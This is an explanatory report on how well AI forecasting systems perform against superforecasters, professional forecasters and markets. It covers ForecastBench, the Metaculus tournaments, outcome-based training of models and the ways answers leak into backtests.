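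Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions made from news events. Training improved its Brier score on 965 other questions from 0.186 to 0.165. About 28.5% of the events in those questions happened, so answering 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204. Training more than doubled the model's lead over that strategy. The team also tried four other proper scoring rules as rewards. Three gave nearly the same Brier score (0.165 to 0.168), while a rule that is most sensitive to forecasts near 50% gave 0.173. All five rules reward honest forecasts in theory, but a model can still learn different things from them when training is short.

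Three of the paper's five authors work for the company Lightning Rod, which also trained a smaller model called Foresight-32B. Metaculus reports that Foresight-32B scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions excluded from its training, against 0.211 for Qwen3-235B, a model about seven times its size that was given only a prompt. But on ForecastBench questions from November 2025, Murphy calculates a Brier Index of 69.3 for Foresight-32B and 70.8 for a baseline that used only market prices and historical frequencies, a difference that could be due to chance. According to Lightning Rod, a later version, Foresight-v3, has since come within the superforecasters' margin of error on ForecastBench.

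OpenForecaster, a method from Max Planck researchers, trains a model on questions drawn from the news and supplies the relevant articles, so the model learns to turn evidence into probabilities but not to find the evidence. Ye and colleagues applied the method to GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, then tested the trained model with search on two benchmarks. Many of the benchmark questions had several possible answers, so the Brier scores run from 0 to 2.

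| Version of GLM-4.5-Air | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| OpenForecaster | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |

OpenForecaster improved results on one benchmark and worsened them on the other, perhaps because the trained model searched and read about a third less than the untrained one. Ye and colleagues' own method, AlphaBet (October 2026), trains searching and forecasting together. The model forecasts each event on several dates before the event resolves, can search only the articles available by each date, and earns a reward for each forecast. This turns 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks, which partly makes up for how slowly real events supply feedback. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

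Ye and colleagues tested the two skills separately by giving several models the same fixed sets of articles. With the same articles, the trained model's score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. The articles that the trained model had found improved other models' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from using evidence better. Many bot makers consider research the main bottleneck, but both views may be right, because AlphaBet could search only a fixed collection of news articles, which limited how much its research could improve.

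The forecasting company Mantic also tuned gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning. According to Metaculus, this raised the model's score in a backtest on Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better), about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Mantic's best combination in testing included the tuned model alongside Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, because the tuned model's errors overlapped less with theirs. As of May 2026, Mantic had not used that combination live.

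All these projects started from open-weight models that were weaker than the best commercial ones. Their results show that training on outcomes can help a weaker model catch up, but not how much it would improve the strongest models.

### Which choices make a difference

Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In its autumn 2025 tournament, the top five bots with scaffolds beat a simple baseline by 5 to 11 points per question. Newer models were raising scores by about 0.9 points a month, so that lead equals roughly 6 to 12 months of progress. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because the five best bots in a large field are likely to owe part of their lead to luck.

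More reasoning also helps. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard version and one that reasoned for longer, and the longer-reasoning version scored higher in all eight pairs. With GPT-5.1, the average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. If longer reasoning made no difference, the probability of this result would be 1 in 256. The evidence is a little weaker than that because all the pairs answered the same questions.

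Evidence on other choices comes mostly from surveys of bot makers. Metaculus received 39 responses about the autumn tournament and later analysed 42 bots from the spring one. The table shows how strongly some features correlated with a bot's score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Feature | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
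| Avoiding very high and very low probabilities | 0.48 (prizewinners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | 0.38 (prizewinners only) | 0.02 |
| Hours spent on development | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Findings that looked useful in autumn had mostly faded by spring. None of the 33 features in the spring survey had a statistically significant effect after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. Surveys this small can miss real benefits, so research breadth may still help, but the case for it is weaker than it looked in autumn.

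The choice of search service seems to matter little. In spring, eleven baseline bots used the same model with different research arrangements, and the two best services, Perplexity's Sonar Pro and AskNews, averaged 3.5 and 3.2 points. But the margins of error were so wide that the range for AskNews overlapped with that of a bot that did no research, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference between services.

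Giving copies of a model different personas brought little or no improvement in two small, informal Metaculus tests. One bot maker started with 13 roles, including proponents, opponents and specialist analysts, but went down to two models because the extra roles added cost without a matching gain in accuracy.

Prompts with "Bayesian" in their title did significantly worse than others in both rounds of Metaculus's prompt experiments, though there were few such prompts. Murphy had more success with a looser version of Bayesian updating, in which the model keeps a written record of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions, and revises it after each search. This raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference for GPT-5.4. Forecasts were less accurate when the model calculated explicit Bayesian updates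 than when it revised its estimate informally.

Dhawka and colleagues found that even successful builders often added complexity that did not help. One bot maker came 20th in autumn with a fairly simple bot, then added more searches, a blend with community forecasts and a formula that made forecasts more extreme. The bot fell to about 63rd in spring. Its maker partly blamed a new rule that stopped the bot from forecasting when it found too little research.

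### Cost and time

In autumn 2025, the top 15 prizewinning bots cost about $1.40 per question to run, compared with $0.50 for the lower half. Winners typically called a language model about 28 times per question, and other entrants 7 times. By spring, cost was only weakly correlated with score (0.17). One bot maker added an expensive reasoning model that used up the daily budget in about four questions, after which the bot answered 50% to every question.

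Bots in the spring tournament had up to 90 minutes to answer each question, and Pro forecasters had three days. Many bots may need much less than 90 minutes. At $1.40 a forecast, answering all 297 scored questions would cost about $420, and an organisation could update a thousand forecasts every day for roughly $500,000 a year.

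## ForecastBench: AI against superforecasters

Several of these systems compete on ForecastBench, the main source for the claim that AI now forecasts as well as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, calls it the only one that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters.

### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks the institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions about future events. Nobody knows the answers yet, so they can't leak to the AI. Half of the questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public data such as share prices, economic statistics, Wikipedia pages and counts of riots. One from September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30-day period over the past year. For each dataset question, entrants give forecasts for up to eight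 dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

The other half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In the same round, these included whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, and whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by the end of September. Some of these platforms aren't markets, but the institute treats the crowd's forecast on each as a market price.

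The institute chooses the questions ten days before forecasts are due and records each question's price that day. On the tournament leaderboard, where developers can use any tools, entrants receive this price with the question. A separate baseline leaderboard tests models with a simple prompt and no price. Claims of parity refer to the tournament leaderboard.

Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so their plain Brier scores are not comparable. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, explains how the institute adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. An entrant's adjusted score is their squared error minus the market's, so a negative score means they beat the market. For example, if the market price implies an 80% chance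 of an event that doesn't happen, the market's squared error is 0.64. A forecaster who said 70% has a squared error of 0.49 and an adjusted score of −0.15, while one who said 90% has a squared error of 0.81 and an adjusted score of +0.17.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the entrants' results. Its statistical model treats each score as the sum of the question's difficulty and the forecaster's skill. If the AI models that took part in both June and September did worse in September, the method rates the September questions as harder and does not penalise a newcomer who answered only those.

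The overall score gives equal weight to market and dataset questions. An August forum post by Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line* cites the institute's simulations of the method, in which rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier score.

New entrants appear on the tournament leaderboard only after 50 days, because early rankings are unstable. Before that, they join a preliminary leaderboard once 225 dataset questions have resolved, which usually takes about ten days. This leaderboard uses only dataset questions, whose shortest forecast horizons are 7 and 30 days, so an entrant's first preliminary ranking depends entirely on one-week forecasts.

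### The July 2026 result

In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the tournament leaderboard, sooner than its trend lines had suggested. Cassi's multi-stage system came closest, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. These three also count as "indistinguishable" by the usual standard, but the case that they match superforecasters is weaker.

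Cassi's system also became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers this significant because these questions often require judgment about one-off events. AI had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Those questions suit AI better because they mostly involve looking up data and working out base rates.

On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters, and the top three came from the company Torchcast. Models have lost such leads before. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did by mid-April. A lead by 17 submissions at once is harder to dismiss as luck, but it is weaker evidence than 17 independent results would be, because some submissions came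 from the same company and many probably answered the same questions.

The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. It also warned that its human data dated from 2024 and that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

### The human baseline

Superforecasters' scores on ForecastBench all come from one exercise in July 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and assigned each of them 20 questions from a set of 200. On average, eight people answered each question, and the median of their forecasts became the baseline. This baseline had a Brier score of 0.096, well ahead of the best AI at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 0.122.

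Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* responded to the July announcement by arguing that continuously improving AI was competing against a two-year-old snapshot of people "working largely alone, with minimal updating". The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its description of the participants as working largely alone is only partly right, because roughly halfway through the nine days Karger and colleagues moved them into a group stage, where they could see one another's forecasts and reasoning and discuss each question.

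Superforecasters at their best work very differently from this. Good Judgment typically puts at least 16 of them on a question, has some challenge the others' reasoning, and combines their forecasts by more elaborate methods than a median. The Good Judgment Project's experiments suggest that teamwork and better ways of combining forecasts both improve accuracy, so a well-organised team would probably have scored better in 2024.

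The lack of updating affects both sides, because AI systems also forecast each market question only once.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* made the opposite complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum, that comparing one AI with the median forecast of a group is unfair to the AI. The complaint applies less to Cassi, whose system combines forecasts from several models.

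Superforecasters have probably not changed much in two years, but the models now answer different questions. GPT-4.5, the leading model in October 2025, had answered none of the questions the superforecasters did. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that comparing the two depended entirely on models that had taken part in the intervening period. On dataset questions, a chain of such models now has to connect 2024 with 2026, because the institute stops using a model to estimate question difficulty once the model's training data is more than a year old. Small errors at each link could add up.

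On market questions, the adjustment uses the market price to link results from different periods, which assumes that beating the price by a given amount was as hard in 2026 as in 2024. The method understates the skill of current AI systems if markets have become more accurate since then, perhaps because traders use AI, and overstates it if recent questions come from thinner markets. Dominus checked one possible distortion, that forecasters find it easier to beat the market when its price is near 50%. Correcting for the mix of questions that the superforecasters answered would change their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

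Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The templates for dataset questions are public, so developers can prepare for them in a way that superforecasters could not in 2024. For example, developers could write a program that estimates how often a share price rises over a month, though they can't memorise answers that don't exist yet. Some market questions are also closer to dataset questions than to the problems that governments and companies bring to forecasters. Good Judgment's examples are whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

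Many market questions also leave little to forecast. Dominus found that about half had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. On those questions, a good forecaster mostly has to stay close to the crowd's price unless there is good reason not to.

### A scale that moves

Scores on market questions are higher than overall scores, and both change over time even for people who make no new forecasts. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues reported overall Brier Index scores of 70.6 for superforecasters and 67.9 for the best AI systems. The table shows only scores on market questions. Good Judgment reported a much larger gap on these questions in April. The August figures come from Dominus and are for 10 and 11 August.

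| Brier Index, market questions only | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Leading AI system (Cassi in August) | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The superforecasters' score fell by 4.7 points although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. To convert an adjusted score into a Brier Index, the institute first adds the average difficulty of all resolved market questions. That average rose from about 0.0562 in April to 0.0769 in August. The superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173 both times, so their index went from

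(1 − √(0.0562 − 0.0173)) × 100 = 80.3

to

(1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) × 100 = 75.6.

AI improved relative to the market between April and August, although the AI scores, 75.8 and 76.6, were close. In April the leading system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but by August Cassi's system was much more accurate than the market. The superforecasters' lead over the market stayed the same.

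Cassi's one-point lead over the superforecasters, which first appeared on 29 June, is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Dominus's 95% interval for the superforecasters' adjusted score corresponds to an index of about 72.6 to 79.6, and the interval for Cassi is about 73.3 to 80.9. Only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions have resolved. Cassi's entry is labelled 10 May 2026, which suggests that its August score came from questions that resolved within about three months. The superforecasters' questions had two years to resolve.

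### Forecasting with the price in view

An AI that is shown an accurate market price can do well by repeating it. GPT-4.5 still led the other models on market questions in October 2025, although newer models had joined. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement did not mention this problem.

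In August, Dominus tested how much information entrants' forecasts add to the market price, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. Dominus first calculated the score for an entrant who simply submitted the market price from the day forecasts were due. That entrant would match the market exactly, for an adjusted score of zero and an index of (1 − √0.0769) × 100, or about 72.3, as in the last row of the table.

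The price that entrants see is ten days older and less accurate. On 3,175 questions where both prices were known, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Adding the difference of 0.0076 to the average difficulty gives the score for copying the price shown:

(1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100 = 70.93.

Three-quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than they would have by copying the price they were given. Cassi scored 5.7 points above that baseline and the superforecasters 4.7, so neither can have simply copied the price. The superforecasters were also shown the price, and one wrote that 36% seemed about right.

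Dominus then tested which differences from the market could be luck. The test covered 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each, including many that are not on the leaderboard. Dominus repeatedly redrew random samples of each entry's questions to see how much its average score varied. With so many tests, some entries will appear to beat the market by chance, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate.

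The adjusted score compares the 442 with a newer price than the one in their prompts. Dominus describes them as having lost to the price they were shown, which would be an easier test. Someone who copied the older price exactly would be expected to score slightly worse than the newer one, so some of the 442 may have been about as accurate as the price in their prompts. The institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right comparison for tournament entrants because their tools allow them to look it up.

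Cassi and the superforecasters would each have passed if tested alone, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that considering them separately is fair because other people had named them before the analysis began. This argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but it is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute named because it was already leading on market questions. Picking the leader from a large field and then testing it on much the same results favours forecasters that were lucky.

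The third step used the institute's own models, which answered the same questions with and without the market price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored higher still. These models had no search or other tools, so the experiment shows how much a basic model gains from the price, but not how Cassi would do without it. There is some evidence that better systems depend less on the price, since Bridgewater's model beat the market with search alone, although searches can also return market prices.

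Dominus also looked for signs that the best entrants had copied market prices. One anonymous entrant had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price. This is weak evidence of copying because so many prices are close to 0% or 100%. Two forecasters who independently think something is nearly impossible may both say 1%.

### Level with superforecasters but not shown to beat the market

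The institute's finding and Dominus's can both be correct because they compare AI with different things. On market questions, Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173. The difference is less than 0.005, and either score could easily be wrong by 0.015, so the data don't show whether Cassi or the superforecasters forecast better. Once Dominus allows for 527 tests, the data also don't show that either one differs from the market, whose score is zero.

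These results are roughly what one would expect if Cassi and the superforecasters were both truly better than the market by 0.02. They would be less likely, but still possible, if both were only as good as the market.

The claim of parity is also broader because it concerns the overall score, half of which comes from dataset questions, where there is no market price to copy or beat. An AI that only equalled the market would add little where an active market exists, but it could be much more useful on questions that nobody trades, if it forecasts about as well without a price.

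### The Federal Reserve test

The *Financial Times* compared an AI forecaster, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper backtested the AI on decisions from November 2024 on and tried to prevent leakage by checking when the model's knowledge ended. The AI did about as well as the market because it drew on market forecasts. By its own explanation, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for the April 2026 meeting. The newspaper concluded that the AI could not yet judge where the market was wrong.

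Superforecasters have a better record against this market. Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data* quotes an earlier *Financial Times* article that found them 30% more accurate on average than futures prices in 2024 and 2025. Before the Fed cut rates at its September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had dipped below 90% before coming back up. Good Judgment also says that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted towards an end to rate rises, while superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right.

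Good Judgment concludes that an AI anchored to market prices cannot resist the market's overreactions. The September case doesn't fit this conclusion very well, because the AI departed from the market, but in the wrong direction.

The evidence is also thin, because the Fed makes eight scheduled decisions a year and the backtest can have covered only about 14. A forecaster who gave the September cut a 100% chance had a squared error of 0, compared with 0.0064 for one who said 92%. Small gains like this add up if the forecaster is always right, but a single surprise would add far more error to a 100% forecast than certainty saved in September. The test does show that an AI can match a busy, well-informed market partly by reading its prices, which is less impressive than matching it independently.

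Good Judgment has since published a live comparison between superforecasters and another market, though without an AI. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on the day before the election, across 16 US Senate races in November 2026. Those scores assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided, but superforecasters would also have been ahead if the Republican had won. They gave Democrats better odds than Polymarket did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all four. Senate races tend to swing together, so the superforecasters' lead may reflect one good judgment about the national mood more than many separate ones.

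### The next superforecaster round

For autumn 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters, updated dataset questions, and questions about quantities as well as yes-or-no events. It appears not to have published results by early December. On 19 November, Alexander still cited the July announcement as the evidence from ForecastBench.

If superforecasters and current AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, the institute will no longer need to compare them through a chain of older models. Good Judgment expects that repeating the 2024 design would only give a newer baseline that would also go out of date. It wants a continuing contest in which both sides can update their forecasts, on topics that public and private decision-makers choose. The organisers will also have to decide how much AI the humans can use, since any help from language models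 would make it harder to separate human skill from AI skill.

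## Metaculus tournaments: AI against professional forecasters

Since 2024, Metaculus has run a series of contests, now called FutureEval, in which a team of top human forecasters, called Pros, and a team of the best AI bots answer the same questions at the same time. The Pros have finished ahead in all six seasons that included them, but their lead in spring and summer 2026 was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

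### How FutureEval works

In spring 2026 Metaculus released a question to the bots every two hours. Topics included the average US petrol price in April and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May. Ten Pros also answered 99 of the 297 scored questions, which Metaculus picked roughly at random from each week's list. The Pros worked in a private tournament, so bots could not copy their forecasts the way ForecastBench entrants can copy a market price.

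Metaculus chose the ten bots with the highest total scores on the other 198 questions, out of 173 that took part. Choosing them on the same 99 questions would have favoured bots that were lucky there, as may have happened with Cassi on ForecastBench. Metaculus then combined the forecasts within each team, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The results therefore compare the combined forecasts of ten AI systems, mostly from different makers, with those of ten people.

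The conditions still differed. The Pros had three days to answer each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots worked separately and had 90 minutes, but the 90 minutes came at the end of the three days, so the bots could use later news than a Pro who had answered on the first day. Some Pros may also have used AI.

### The head-to-head score

The head-to-head score on a question is

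100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. It equals the difference between the teams' logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100. A negative score means the Pros did better.

Suppose the bots give an event 70% and the Pros give it 80%. If it happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.7/0.8) = −13.4. If it doesn't, the bots gave 30% to the actual outcome and the Pros gave 20%, so the score is 100 × ln(0.3/0.2) = +40.5. If the Pros are exactly right and such events happen 80% of the time, the average is

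0.8 × (−13.4) + 0.2 × 40.5 = −2.6.

The ten-percentage-point error lowers the bots' average score by only 2.6 points per question, while the score on any single question is either −13.4 or +40.5. Because individual scores vary so much, detecting such a small average difference takes many questions.

### Six seasons of results

The last column of the table converts each average into a more familiar form, the probability the bots typically gave the actual outcome when the Pros gave it 80%.

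| Season | Head-to-head score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 73% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 80% |

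The first four seasons show no clear trend. The scores seem to get worse, but the intervals are so wide that the bots' true level could have been −15 throughout. By the second quarter of 2025, the Pros were clearly better. According to Metaculus, if the teams had been equally good, the Pros would have had a lead as large as the one that quarter about once in 100,000 tournaments.

The bots then gained almost 19 points by spring 2026, about four times the standard error of the change, so luck is very unlikely to explain the gain. Newer models and better scaffolds probably both contributed. Metaculus reports no Pro comparison for autumn 2025, so the series can't show whether the gap closed gradually or all at once.

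In summer 2026 the Pros led by 0.26 points per question. Wilson gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart about 93% of the time. The summer result is closer to zero than the spring result but less precise, since its interval in the table, calculated from that p-value, is wider. Wilson found that the change since spring could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

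Only the best bots are nearly on par with the Pros. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08 against the Pros, about as badly as the top ten did in 2024.

### What 99 questions can show

Metaculus warns against reading the spring result as a tie, because the test was too small to establish one. The spring interval extends 3.62 points either side of the average. With 99 questions, that implies that scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points. The number of questions needed to detect an average edge of d points is roughly

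n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 18 / d)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the edge if it exists. For an edge of one point, n is about 2,500 questions. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than eight years, by which time the bots would be completely different.

Even 2,500 questions may be too few. If the summer tournament also had about 100 Pro questions, its standard deviation was about 32 points, and detecting a one-point edge would take about 8,000 questions.

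Larger differences take far fewer questions to detect, because the number needed falls with the square of the edge. At the spring level of variation, about 100 questions are enough to detect an edge of five points, which is the difference between giving 80% and giving 76% to what happened. The spring tournament would therefore probably have shown a Pro lead of five points or more, and almost certainly one as large as the lead in 2025.

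Pooling the two 2026 seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about −1.0, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 2.1. If the Pros gave 80% to what happened, that interval is equivalent to the bots giving it between 77% and 82%. This is good evidence that the best bots are now close to the Pros as a team, but no evidence that they are ahead. The Pros could still have a lead that some users would pay for.

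In the spring tournament, the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions, which would happen only about 1% of the time if each team had an even chance of winning each one. The bots nearly made up for this in the average by winning their questions by larger margins. This may be because they were more cautious. In the example above, a team that says 70% when the right answer is 80% loses slightly on four questions out of five and wins heavily on the fifth. Many language models tend to stay too close to 50%, which would fit this explanation, but the bots may also have known more about a few surprising events.

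Results differed by type of question too.

| Question type | Pro questions, spring 2026 | Score, April–June 2025 | Score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 63 | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | 9 | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | 27 | −23.2 | +3.47 |

Metaculus gives these breakdowns little credence because the samples are small. If the pattern is real, the bots did well in spring largely because of numeric questions, where forecasters spread their probability over a range of values. On some of these questions, bots have an advantage unrelated to forecasting skill. When the answer had to be a whole number, such as Airbus's monthly deliveries, some bot makers raised their scores by putting all the probability on whole numbers and none on the decimals between them. People can't easily do this because they have to draw their forecasts by clicking on a screen. Metaculus changes the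 format of such questions when it discovers the problem, so this probably explains only part of the bots' lead, if any.

### Individual Pros and individual bots

Metaculus also ranks Pros and bots individually. In spring, Pros took nine of the top ten places, and only GreeneiBot2 and one of Preseen's bots finished above the lowest-ranked Pro. In summer, Pros took six of the top ten, including the first four.

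The Pros' lead over the bots looks larger in these rankings than in the team scores, partly because of how the contest works. Each Pro could see what the other nine thought before settling on a forecast, so even an "individual" Pro forecast had some of the benefit of teamwork. The bots made their forecasts without seeing one another's, and Metaculus combined them afterward.

The ranking also uses total points, which penalises bots that miss questions. Another Preseen bot answered only 71 of the 99 and came 15th, although its average of 23.2 points per question was the fifth best. That average had a margin of error of about 12 points, so the bot may have been lucky with the questions it answered. Missing questions is still a fault in a forecaster that people hope to rely on.

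For a company choosing between one bot and one Pro, the individual ranking is the more relevant comparison, and the Pros still did better on it in summer. But seven of the top ten bot makers in spring were hobbyists with modest resources, competing for shares of a $50,000 prize pool. A tournament measures only the systems entered, so it may understate what a well-funded laboratory could build.

### The Metaculus Cup

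The results that attracted the most attention came from a different contest, the Metaculus Cup, which is the platform's most popular tournament for people, according to Metaculus (2026). Bots can enter but can't win prizes. According to Astral Codex Ten, the tournament has about fifty questions a season, on subjects such as the Nepali elections and whether the United States would attack Iran.

AI's rankings in the Cup have risen steadily. In June 2025 the best bot came 25th. That summer, Mantic's system came eighth out of 549, the first top-ten finish by a bot, according to press coverage quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). Mantic came fourth in the autumn, and Preseen came third in spring 2026, behind two humans. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, against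 621 for the leading human, and bots held five of the top ten places. Alexander cites *The Economist*'s September coverage of the Cup to support the view that AI now equals or beats top humans.

Finishing eighth out of 549 is less impressive than a place in the top 1.5% suggests, because most entrants answer only some of the questions and so have little chance of a high total. *AI forecasting in 2026* illustrates this with Metaculus's own baseline bots. In summer 2025 one of them came 37th out of 551 entrants, in the top 7%. It also came 37th among the 51 entrants who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom third of that group.

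The bot had the same rank in both lists, so everyone who finished above it, including Mantic, must have been in the group of 51. The same reasoning applies to the next two Cups.

| Cup | Best AI | Among all entrants | Among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Mantic | 8th of about 550 | 8th of 51 |
| Autumn 2025 | Mantic | 4th of 539 | 4th of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen | 3rd of 1,130 | 3rd of 54 |

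Placing third among 54 persistent forecasters is still very good, but most of the 54 were amateurs who chose to enter, not Pros.

Luck also plays a larger part in the Cup than in FutureEval. GreeneiBot2's average in the spring comparison with individual Pros had a margin of error of about 6 points over 94 questions, and the same variation would give a margin of about 8 points over 50. The nine Pros who finished above it had averages within 5 points of one another, so a 50-question contest could have put them in almost any order. Astral Codex Ten reported that few of the spring Cup's top ten were near the top again in the interim summer table, as one would expect if luck decided many of the places.

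The best AI's rank also depends on how many bots enter. As more companies and hobbyists take part, one of their bots becomes more likely to finish near the top, even if no bot has improved. Far more humans than bots enter, so a human winner doesn't show that people are better forecasters either. FutureEval avoids this problem by choosing its teams before comparing them.

De Neufville calls Cup placings "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions", although he works with Preseen and could have emphasized its third place. Still, the climb from 25th to the top few places in about a year is consistent with the FutureEval scores, which improved sharply over much the same period. Metaculus (2026) has scheduled the current Cup to end on 1 January 2027. A bot could win it without being better than the Pros, because many of them may not have entered.

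## Testing forecasts without waiting for the outcome

Live tournaments take months to produce a score, and can take years to detect a small difference between forecasters. Developers want to know within days whether a change to their system has helped, and waiting for the outcome is impractical for a forecast about 2050. They mostly rely on backtests, which test a system on past events whose outcomes are known. For questions that nobody can settle yet, they can check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other, or compare them with those of other good forecasters.

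### How answers leak into a backtest

In a backtest, the AI forecasts events that have already happened, using only information that was available at an earlier date. Developers can score thousands of forecasts in a day this way, but the scores mean little if the outcomes leak to the AI. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how easily that happens.

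A model can learn the outcome from its training data. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff to warn users about outdated answers, but the data may include later material. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues asked the model when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Testing a model only on events after its release is safer but leaves fewer events to test.

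Search results can also leak information from after the forecast date. Search engines can limit results to pages from before a given date, but publishers often update pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to January–September 2024. One result, dated 14 January, mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee did not announce until October. Alur and colleagues asked a search service about a company's shares with a cutoff of July 2024, and it returned the July 2025 price from a live display on a page.

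Search rankings can leak information about later events, even when the pages themselves are old and unedited. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only after the pandemic began. Filtering out individual pages can't fix this. An older or simpler search algorithm could, but it would probably find worse evidence.

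The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question only if she had already died. An AI that knows the date of the backtest can answer "no" without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found this problem in at least 3.8% of one dataset and 10% of another. Developers can avoid it by using only questions for which they could have confirmed either answer by the time of the test.

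Questions written from news reports after the event have a similar problem. One such question is whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened.

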